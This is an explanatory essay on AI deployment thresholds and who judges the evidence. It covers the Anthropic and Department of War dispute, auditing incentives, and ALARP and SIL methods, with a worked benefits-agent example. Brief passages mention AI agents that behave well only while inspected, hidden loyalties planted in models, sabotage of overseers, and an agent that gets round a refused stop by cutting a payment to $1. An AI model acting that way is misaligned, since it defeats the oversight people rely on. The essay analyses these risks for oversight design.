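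But an agency can complete the process without adequate evidence. Suppose the benefits agency tests its agent on 50 old files and finds no errors. By the rule of three, the agent could still be wrong in about 6% of claims, or 120,000 a year. The agency writes its impact assessment, trains its staff and sets up an appeal line. The official reads the internal reviewer's comment that 50 files aren't many, and signs. The agency could then report that it had followed all seven American practices, and its paperwork might look better than that of an agency that had tested 30,000 files but was late with its training plan.

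The comparison with nuclear regulation also supports the critics. A nuclear operator has to convince an outside inspector who can refuse permission, whereas for most of the systems here, an agency or its supplier judges its own evidence. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) therefore asks Canada to make safety cases mandatory for advanced AI in federal institutions, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. That seems reasonable for an agent that can stop someone's income, though excessive for one that books meetings.

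Because tasks differ, regulators can set different error limits for different tasks, as they already do for American clinical laboratories. A rule could also require each agency to set its own limit. Before testing, the agency would publish that limit, the number and kind of cases it would use, and its caseworkers' own error rate. An outsider would then draw the test cases at random, which would make it much harder to pass by using easy ones. This would add little to the testing a benefits agency ought to do anyway, and claimants could at least see how many wrong decisions it was prepared to accept.

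## Who decides that the evidence is enough

Most rules for civilian agencies let the agency or its supplier decide whether an AI system's test results are good enough. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, fell out over which of them should decide. Anthropic thought its models weren't reliable enough to run weapons without a person, while the department thought a supplier shouldn't limit what the military could lawfully do with a product.

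### Anthropic and the Department of War

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The contract terms for military work always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military platform, the defence department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

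Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance on different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Better evidence could change that answer. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where the law allows it, so no test result would remove this objection. It resembles a reserved decision, except that a supplier has reserved it. Reliability also had some bearing on surveillance, because Anthropic told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

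Neither Anthropic nor the department was in a good position to judge alone whether Claude could run a particular weapon. Anthropic trains the model and studies how it fails. But once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic can't see what users ask it, can't alter it or shut it down, and has no technical means of enforcing its contract terms. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic doesn't supervise those tests. The department knows far more than Anthropic about the weapons, the targets and the rules of engagement. Amodei says Anthropic offered to work with the department on improving reliability, and that the department did not accept.

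Amodei's statement also gives no failure rate for Claude and no standard that a future model would have to meet, so an outsider can't tell how far short the models fall or what evidence would change Anthropic's position.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. The department's best argument is that voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but can't remove a company's chief executive. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If so, a commander might have had to wait for a private company's permission during an attack.

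But legal permission doesn't show that a system works. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) describes lawfulness as a minimum requirement that doesn't establish whether adequate technical safety standards exist, and says AI companies don't yet have mature testing for high-stakes national security work. If the benefits agent's vendor told the agency that its model was too unreliable for disability claims, that would be useful evidence, even if the law allowed an agent to decide those claims.

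### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic refused the department's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

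In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The department had given its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Michael, which described Claude as a "black box" that a hostile company could disable during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. She did not question the department's freedom to choose another supplier.

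On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority relied on a broader law from 2018, under which a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. Anthropic can't change a model the Pentagon already has, but it shapes the behaviour of each new version through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

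Both sides had used the model's unpredictability as an argument. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The judges treated unpredictability as a reason to let the department exclude Anthropic, although it applies equally to the companies that will replace Anthropic.

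Judge Karen Henderson told the hearing that she saw no sign of malice or sabotage by Anthropic, Courthouse News reported. In her dissent, she warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A supplier that thinks its model is unfit for a task now has a reason to keep quiet, and if it does, the department would lose a warning that its own tests might not provide. Other suppliers may still feel free to report faults, because the department excluded Anthropic over a contract term, not a bad test result.

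On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that in September, while the case was unresolved, the department was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

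Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, so nobody independent has answered the question that started the dispute.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense has its own procedure for deciding whether the evidence is enough. Its Directive 3000.09, last overhauled in January 2023, covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

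Most such weapons need approval from senior officials twice, once before formal development and again before anyone fields them. The second approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They have to confirm several things:

- Tests under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do, show that the weapon is reliable and effective.
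- The design minimises the chance and the consequences of attacking the wrong target or escaping its operators' control.
- Trained operators can understand what the weapon is doing, and can switch it on and off.
- Lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

If the weapon's behaviour changes, for example because it learns from new data, it must be tested again. The whole process resembles a safety case, though the directive sets no failure rate. The strength of the evidence should match the possible consequences of a mistake.

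Some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, don't need the senior approvals. The deputy secretary can waive the approvals, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Everyone who approves or waives works for the department that wants the weapon, but the three approvers represent different parts of it. An under secretary for policy may worry about consequences that a programme manager would overlook.

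The directive is also department policy, not law, so a contract for "all lawful uses" wouldn't by itself require the department to follow it. The Secretary could relax the directive without asking the supplier. Congress requires the department to report any change within 30 days, but not to get congressional consent.

By 2026, the wider policy increasingly favoured speed. In January Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts, under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The Federation of American Scientists notes that the department's strategy documents also call for a "wartime" approach to removing obstacles in testing and deployment. Hegseth had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half in May 2025. The directive's approvers can ask for excellent evidence, but they need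 people who can judge whether the evidence they receive meets that standard.

### What each judge can see and gain

The benefits agency could choose among several judges for its own agent, and a private company would have a few more:

| Possible judge | What it can see | What it gains from a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Training, internal tests and faults found by other customers, but often little of the actual use | A sale, to a customer who may find it hard to leave |
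| Buying agency | Its own cases, staff and complaints, but the model only from outside | A shorter backlog and a launch on schedule |
| Government testing body | Models from several companies, sometimes before release, but little of any one agency's work | Good relations with the companies whose cooperation it needs |
| Independent assessor | Whatever the company or the contract allows | Fees, or an invitation to come back |
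| Legislature | What it can demand from officials, usually after the launch | Faster services for voters, though the opposition may gain more from a scandal |
| Company board | Mostly summaries that managers have prepared | Lower costs and higher profits |
| Internal audit | Records and staff throughout the company, but it may lack the skill to test a model | Little directly, though managers can affect its budget and careers |
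| Insurer | What the applicant discloses, and claims from similar customers | A premium, minus whatever it later pays out |

The American government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Under an earlier name, it signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that let it test their models before release. It can compare models as no single agency could, and it might find a weakness in the model behind the benefits agent, but it wouldn't know that one county's rent records are always three months late. The Commerce Department also promotes American industry, which gives the center some reason to be lenient with American companies.

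A company's directors have a legal reason to ask for evidence. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Delaware judge ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue Boeing's directors, because the board allegedly had no committee or regular process for overseeing aircraft safety. The parties settled for $237.5 million. But a board can meet its duty of oversight by setting up a reporting system and paying attention to it, even if it can't tell whether 50 test files are enough.

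Internal auditors can examine the work more closely. They might find that the people reviewing the agent's work approve a file every 20 seconds, and report this to the board's audit committee without going through the manager who wants to launch it.

Insurers are unusual because they lose money if they approve a bad system. Since January 2026, the standard policy wordings that many American insurers use have included optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. A company that can't buy cover learns that somebody with money at stake doubts its agent, or at least can't price the risk. But insurers care only about losses they would have to pay for, so they have no financial reason to count a claimant who is wrongly refused and never sues. They are also little help to a national benefits agency, because governments usually bear their own losses.

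Every judge in the table either can't see everything or has something to gain, so it makes sense to divide the work. The vendor can report how the model fails, the agency can supply the cases, and someone neither of them chose can mark the results. How many wrong refusals are acceptable is a political question, and a minister should answer it in public because technical skill doesn't qualify a vendor or an auditor to do so.

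### Auditors chosen by their clients

The UK government wants a larger market of independent firms that check AI systems. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, it estimated that 524 companies in Britain already sold such services and added about £1 billion a year to the economy. It also identified four problems: customers can't easily tell good assurance from bad, too few people have the right mix of skills, assessors often can't get the information they need, and the methods need more research.

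The government considered accrediting assurance firms or certifying their methods, but thought it was too early because the technical standards weren't mature. It decided to start with individual assessors. A group of professional bodies and other experts would write a voluntary code of ethics, then a description of the skills assessors need, as steps towards professional certification. The group would also set out what information assessors should receive. The government promised £11 million to develop new assurance methods.

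This order is sensible, because accrediting firms against poor standards would only make bad audits look official. But certification deals mainly with competence. The client would still choose and pay the assessor, so even a skilled assessor who wants repeat business would have a reason to be lenient.

Good experimental evidence from a different industry shows that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied several hundred factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone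 repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

Auditing an AI agent takes more judgement than reading a pollution meter, so false reports would be harder to detect and the effect might be larger or smaller. The remedy still seems worth copying. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, fund them and assign them to audits. A government could do something simpler for its own agencies by keeping a list of qualified assessors, drawing one at random for each high-stakes agent, and paying them from a central budget.

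### Assessors inside the AI companies

An independent assessor with only a customer's access can easily miss a hidden aim. Two AI companies have recently let assessors further in.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

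OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope of work. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The effect of these terms depends on what is redacted and how long publication is delayed. The public loses little if a redaction hides a model's design, but hiding how often a monitor failed could remove the main finding. A delay of a few weeks while OpenAI fixes a security hole is reasonable, but a report published after a benefits agency has signed a three-year contract comes too late. Assessors could reduce these problems by stating how much they removed and whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusion.

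Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The comparison fairly describes their access, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR can publish what it finds, and a company that disliked its reports could end or narrow the arrangement, though doing so would look bad. Even bank examiners can become too deferential. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, found this among the New York Fed's own supervisors before the financial crisis.

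These arrangements are still clearly better than a company's own assurances, particularly for questions about training and monitoring that a customer can't investigate. Because they concern the companies and their models, a benefits agency could learn from an assessor that a model rarely sabotages its overseers, but it would still have to find out for itself how often its agent misreads a payslip.

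### Loyalty to the executive

A government may be a poor judge of whether an AI model is secretly loyal to it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the executive branch has every reason to check whether a model secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but no reason to check whether it favours the executive itself. Yet the official bodies now able to evaluate the most advanced models all belong to the executive.

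The executive also has considerable power over the developers. It signs their contracts, licenses exports of the chips they train on, enforces competition law and decides which products agencies may buy. The foundation thinks a hidden loyalty could arise without anyone ordering it. A company whose business depends on an evaluator may learn what the evaluator likes and train its models accordingly. In the benefits office, an agent could then be slightly quicker to suspect fraud by members of a union that opposes the president.

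The dispute with Anthropic gives this argument some support because it shows what a company can lose by openly refusing the executive. But the department asked for fewer limits on its use of Claude, and nothing in the dispute suggests that it wanted a hidden loyalty. The foundation cites laboratory experiments in which researchers planted hidden aims, but no case in which an official has asked for one.

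The foundation's remedy is an evaluator that answers to Congress, either inside the Government Accountability Office or in a new body. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use, including ordinary commercial ones, and publish its results where possible. The foundation thinks developers might welcome this, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty in a model could truthfully reply that somebody would find it.

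Elections might already provide a reason to check, since a new president would want to know whether the agents in every department still favoured the last one. But that check could come years too late, and it fails completely if the agents' hidden loyalty helps the sitting president stay in power.

Congress has its own interests too, and a majority from the president's party might not fund a thorough audit. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a 15-year term, which offers some protection. The foundation also accepts that access to test a model can become a way to shape it, and that risk would also apply to an evaluator under Congress.

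The law also limits who can decide. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't give executive power to the head of the Government Accountability Office, because Congress can remove that official. An evaluator in that office could probably test models and report on them, but not decide which ones agencies may use. Public reports would still be valuable, since an executive branch that ignored a finding that a model had a hidden loyalty would have to do so openly.

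### Whether AI companies have lowered the bar

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. She thinks AI companies have already taken too much control of the decision. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West argue that societies spent decades, starting in the Cold War, settling how much risk to accept from nuclear and military systems, and that AI companies and safety organisations close to them have replaced those thresholds with weaker and vaguer ones of their own. Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism".

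Khlaaf and West think the meaning of "safety" has changed along with the thresholds. To a safety engineer, a system is safe if it is sufficiently unlikely to hurt anyone where people use it. AI companies often use the word to refer to whether a model shares human values or could help somebody build a biological weapon. A model could do well on both and still misidentify a vehicle once in every 50 images, which would be unacceptable in a weapon. Khlaaf and West also blame talk of an arms race with China for making lower standards seem necessary. They argue that unreliable military AI would damage American security, and that AI models should meet the same thresholds as other safety-critical systems.

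AI companies could reply that their thresholds cover dangers the older ones never addressed, such as a system that behaves well only while it is being inspected. On this view the new tests add to existing standards, and nobody has proposed that an aircraft maker skip its usual certification because a language model passed a test for bioweapons knowledge. It is also unclear how a language model could meet the strictest traditional targets, since nobody can show by testing that it fails only once in a billion times. Khlaaf and West would presumably answer that a model that can't meet the target shouldn't do the job. That answer is strong when the model would be used in a weapon, but weaker when it would work in a benefits office, whose human caseworkers have never met such a target either.

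Anthropic's refusal complicates Khlaaf and West's argument, because the company wanted a stricter limit than its military customer did. But it also supports their point about who decides, because Anthropic chose the limit itself, without a public threshold. It had already dropped most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, and it still allowed operational planning and offensive cyber operations, where an unreliable model could also get people killed. Khlaaf and West want democratic institutions to set the acceptable level of harm for such uses, and neither Anthropic's contract terms nor "all lawful uses" gives them that role.

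## How a threshold could be set for a given task

An institution with the authority to decide how much harm an AI agent may do must still choose a number. Safety regulators and engineers have four established ways to choose one: comparing the system with the people it replaces, setting an absolute limit, requiring every precaution worth its cost, and assigning one of four standard levels of reliability. These methods weren't designed for AI agents, but an agency can combine their useful parts. All the figures below for the benefits agency and the treasury agent are invented to illustrate the method.

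### Matching or beating the human baseline

The simplest threshold is the caseworkers' error rate. If they get 4 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the agency could require the AI agent to get no more than 4 wrong, or no more than 2 in case the tests missed something. Claimants can understand such a rule, and it doesn't hold software to a standard that the staff never met.

The baseline is little help with harms that caseworkers can't cause, such as stopping a whole day's payments. It can also make a bad record acceptable. If caseworkers stop 100,000 payments a year and get 4 in 1,000 of those decisions wrong, an agent that matched them would wrongly stop 400 payments a year, which the agency might decide it should never have tolerated.

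### Absolute limits

British industry widely uses the risk limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, is normally unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if the organisation has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE describes these figures as guidelines, and most industries keep risks well below the upper limits.

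A limit on each person's risk works poorly for an agent that deals with everybody. If 2 million people each ran a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, about 200 of them would die every year, which no minister could defend. HSE recognises that the total may be unacceptable even when each person's risk is low. It also has a separate limit for large accidents, under which an accident that would kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A benefits agency similarly needs one limit for ordinary errors and another for failures in which the agent stops thousands of payments at once.

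There is no comparable agreed limit for wrongly stopped payments, so the agency would have to choose its own. The British framework grew out of nuclear regulation, but according to a document published by ONR, other industries don't have to use exactly the same limits, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Under British law, an employer that meets the limit must still reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the test from a 1949 court case, Edwards v. National Coal Board. The employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would avert.

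Suppose an extra check on rent records would cost the benefits agency $60,000 a year and prevent 20 wrongly stopped payments, each of which does $2,000 of harm. The check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, because it costs more than the $40,000 of harm it prevents. Under HSE's guidance, the agency would probably have to adopt it anyway, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

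This rule suits agents well in one respect, because many software checks are cheap. But HSE expects employers to start from recognised good practice whatever their estimate of the risk, and there is little settled good practice for AI agents yet. The agency could always avoid the agent's errors by leaving the decisions with caseworkers. To judge whether that is reasonable, it has to count the harm that slow decisions do to claimants among the drawbacks.

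### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants use safety integrity levels, or SILs, from the international standard IEC 61508. A safety function, such as a valve that closes when the pressure gets too high, acts only when something goes wrong. Each time it has to act is called a demand, and the SIL limits how often it may fail on demand. The ranges below come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024). The last column applies the rule of three to the weakest performance each level allows.

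| Level | Average chance of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 30,000 |

Engineers can work out the safety integrity level (SIL) they need from how often a safety system will be needed and how often they can tolerate an accident, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains. Suppose that about once a year a faulty payroll file makes the benefits agent try to stop thousands of payments, and the agency could tolerate those payments being stopped once in 200 years. The program that blocks these attempts may then fail on at most 1 in 200, which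 falls within SIL 2. Testers could support that figure by simulating 600 attempts, provided the program blocked all of them.

SILs suit a small fixed program like this one, but they fit the agent itself badly. The benefits agent works continuously rather than only in emergencies, deciding about 1,000 claims an hour. For continuous functions, even SIL 1 requires less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. An agent that wrongly stopped 200 payments a year would do so about once every ten working hours, which is 10,000 times the rate SIL 1 allows.

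SIL calculations also deal with random hardware failures. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, states that one generally can't quantify the probability of systematic failures, such as design errors in software. A manufacturer can still claim a level by meeting all the standard's requirements, but can't claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 demands for a single system.

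The draft applies to two of three classes of AI software. For the third class, its SILs can apply only to the hardware that runs the software. A language model would probably be in the third class, because known methods can't adequately verify it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

### Proposals for agents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report that sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the principle of "validated deployment", the criteria for releasing an agent should depend on its autonomy, the sensitivity of its work and the range of things it can do. The organisation that uses the agent sets the criteria, which also cover updates, withdrawal and when to widen or narrow the agent's authority. Outside evaluators check that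 the agent meets the criteria.

This is a good description of what a threshold should do, but it contains no failure rates. The companion report also covers only agents that malfunction or are attacked or misused. It leaves out agents that pursue misaligned goals while working as their engineers built them.

Other proposals tie human approval to the loss an action could cause. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), by an architect at IBM, describes four grades of control that a bank might want. The agent would carry out small, reversible actions by itself, and staff would check intermediate ones afterwards. Actions above a certain amount or level of risk would need a person's approval in advance, and the agent would not be allowed to take some actions at all. Goujon leaves the amounts for future work.

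*AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), suggests that the need for human approval should also depend on context and confidence, though the agent's stated confidence is a poor guide.

Someone also has to sort the agent's actions by risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The software holds up safe actions if the categories are too coarse, but the sorting rules are hard to maintain if there are too many fine distinctions.

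The same action may be reversible in one organisation and irreversible in another. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 incidents and found that what users could see, stop and undo depended on how the agent was set up, not on the model alone. An agency can therefore make an error less harmful without changing the model.

### Working back from the harm

The benefits agency could start by deciding how many people it is prepared to see harmed. If it accepts 200 wrongly stopped payments a year in 2 million decisions, the limit is 1 in 10,000, and it would need about 30,000 decisions with no wrongly stopped payments to support that limit. If it accepts only two a year, the limit is 1 in a million, and it would need about 3 million such decisions, which is its whole caseload for 18 months.

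The agency can avoid most of the checking by examining only the decisions to stop a payment. If there are 100,000 of these a year, a limit of 200 wrong stops is 1 in 500, and 1,500 stops checked without finding an error would be enough. A limit of two a year is 1 in 50,000 and requires 150,000 stops without an error. That is a twentieth of the checking otherwise needed, but the stops still take 18 months to accumulate.

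Now suppose the agency decides that at most two people a year may suffer lasting harm, such as losing their home, because of a wrong stop. To be cautious, it assumes that every wrong stop does lasting harm unless something prevents it. It then adds three safeguards. The payment software is set to stop a payment only if the tax office has a matching record of new income, which prevents half of the wrong stops. Payments continue for two weeks after the claimant gets a warning letter, and four in five of the claimants still facing a wrong stop reply in time. If a claimant appeals after that, payments restart within two days and continue until a caseworker has looked at the case.

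| Safeguards in place | Wrong stops that still do lasting harm | Wrong stops the agent may attempt in a year | Clean stops needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 2 | 150,000 |
| Rule check | 1 in 2 | 4 | 75,000 |
| Rule check and two weeks' notice | 1 in 10 | 20 | 15,000 |
| All three, if half of the remaining claimants appeal in time | 1 in 20 | 40 | 7,500 |
| All three, if nine in ten do | 1 in 100 | 200 | 1,500 |

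The safeguards reduce the proof required by a factor of 20 to 100, depending on how many people appeal. Planning on 20 would be wise, because people who don't open the warning letter are also less likely to appeal, so the two safeguards will often fail together. The agency can estimate the shares from its caseworkers' past mistakes, by looking for wrongly stopped payments in a random sample of old files and counting how many were corrected before the rent was due.

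Rule checks can also look more effective than they are. *agent-risk* (2026) tested software that could refuse an agent's action, after which the agent could try again. The pass mark, set in advance, required 95% confidence that harm occurred in at most 25% of runs and that the agent succeeded in at least 37%. Treating every refusal in the logs as final would have led to approval of one version of the software that failed the same standard in live runs. A benefits agent that was refused permission to stop a payment might reduce it to $1 instead, so the agency has to count what happens after a refusal.

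A check that nobody can override also causes delays. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which is about software development, describes this as trading silent failures for stalled work. If the rule check held up 5,000 stops a year and each took a caseworker 45 minutes, the agency would need two or three more caseworkers.

### Separate thresholds for paying, reducing and stopping

The agency should treat paying, reducing and stopping as separate handovers because they do different kinds of harm. Suppose that each year 1.7 million decisions pay a claim in full, 200,000 reduce a payment and 100,000 stop one. The thresholds might look like this:

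| | Paying | Reducing | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable error rate | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,500, while the safeguards work |
| Evidence | At most 4 errors in 4,600 payments, counting double payments as errors | At most 4 errors in 9,200 reductions, with separate results for disabled claimants | No errors in 7,500 stops, measured results for each safeguard, and a hired team's failed attempt to get round the limits |
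| Approver | Head of benefits operations | Chief executive, after a randomly assigned assessor has marked the tests | Chief executive, after the same kind of assessment, within a limit that the minister has set in public |
| Evidence expiry | 12 months, or a new model | 6 months, or a new model, tool or benefit rule | 6 months, or any of those changes, or a change to the letters or appeals |
| Trigger for withdrawal | 6 errors in a monthly sample of 1,000 | 4 errors in a monthly sample of 1,000 | 2 errors in a monthly sample of 500, one case of lasting harm, or appeals that take more than two days |

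People would still decide whether to stop the only income of someone who would lose their home.

Paying needs the least evidence because the agency bears most of the cost. The highest acceptable error rate would result in 3,400 wrong payments a year. If each cost $300, the total would be about $1 million, which the agency could budget for. The tests must check for double payments because, as *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) explains, an agent can pass an ordinary test even when an action it repeated took effect twice.

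The test for stopping allows no errors, so it would reject many good agents. A fairer version that allowed four errors would need 22,900 stops, which would take ten people a year to mark. The agency should expect stopping to be the last task it hands over, if it hands it over at all.

Evidence expiry means a date or a change after which earlier evidence no longer counts. Expiry dates deal with gradual changes that nobody announces, such as new kinds of fraud. Comparing the expiry period with the time needed to collect the evidence also shows whether a threshold is realistic. If the evidence takes 18 months to collect and expires after six, testing alone can never keep the agent's authority in force. At 400 stops a day, the agency could collect 7,500 in about 19 working days, though it should spread them over several months. Checking 7,500 stops twice a year would take about seven reviewers,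 while having caseworkers decide every stop would take 45.

If an agent made exactly as many errors as permitted, each sampling trigger would go off by chance in less than one month in 50. If it made five times as many, the monthly sample would reveal this more than nine times in ten for payments, but only about one time in four for stops. The agency therefore has to rely more on complaints and appeals to detect errors in stops.

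The authority to stop payments can lapse even if the agent's accuracy hasn't fallen. If the appeals office has a three-week queue, the safeguards no longer prevent lasting harm in 19 of every 20 wrong stops. Once the authority lapses, payments continue until a caseworker can review them, so the delay costs the agency money but doesn't leave claimants unable to pay their rent.

### A company's treasury agent

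A treasury agent moves a company's cash between accounts, repays its loans and invests spare money overnight. Its mistakes mostly cost money, and the company that chose to use it bears most of the loss, so the company can set the threshold by comparing losses with savings. Suppose the agent makes 50,000 transfers a year and saves $1.5 million, and a wrong transfer costs $4,000 on average after the company recovers what it can. The company breaks even if 7.5 transfers in 1,000 go wrong. At 1 in 1,000, errors would cost it about $200,000 a year, and 3,000 transfers without an error, or about three weeks' work, would support that limit.

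A low average loss doesn't protect the company from one enormous loss. Software can cap each transfer and the running total. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for agents in general. With a cap of $2 million a day and insurance for anything above $250,000, the worst day would cost the company $250,000, if the insurer paid. The company should check that the policy doesn't exclude AI and settle who is liable for the agent's losses, which Goujon lists among the questions still open for banks. Goujon adds that the US Federal Reserve's current guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank can apply it to a treasury agent only by analogy.

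Insurance does much less for someone who loses a home because the benefits agent stopped a payment. The agency can repay the money, but that may not get the home back, and the claimant never agreed to take the risk. A treasury agent could do similar harm if it delayed wages, so the company might not give the agent access to the payroll account.

### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

A critic could object that these calculations rest on guesses. Nobody knows in advance whether half of claimants or nine in ten would appeal, so an official who wants to launch can choose the figure that supports doing so. Some safety consultants are unhappy with the older targets too, as the title of Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues' *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* suggests. In a worked example from The 61508 Association, the estimated risk reduction from a shutdown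 system fell from a factor of 777 to 295 once the calculation allowed for more parts failing together and for inspections that miss some faults.

Both figures are still in SIL 2, though. Bands that cover a factor of ten leave room for rough estimates, and the benefits agency could use them too. It mainly needs to know whether the agent's error rate has to be nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and rough assumptions will often be enough to decide that. Writing the assumptions down also lets other people dispute them. A welfare charity that knows how few of its clients appeal could tell the agency to plan on 7,500 clean stops instead of 1,500.

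The limits that tests support are also upper bounds on the error rate, not estimates of it. The Open University explains that when a one-in-a-million figure is such a bound, the actual risk is probably much lower and could be zero. An agency that refuses to choose a number still accepts whatever error rate its tests failed to rule out.

The objection is stronger when the harm falls mainly on one group and the average doesn't show it. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, which is below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. People were still concerned, particularly because some landlords put their tenants at risk to avoid paying for simple safety checks, and HSE took enforcement action. If most of the benefits agent's wrong stops fell on the claimants with mismatched names, the agency should treat that as a failure, whatever the average is.

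Even a very low error rate would not protect the agency from an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to do harm, so the agency would still need the program that halts a surge of stops.
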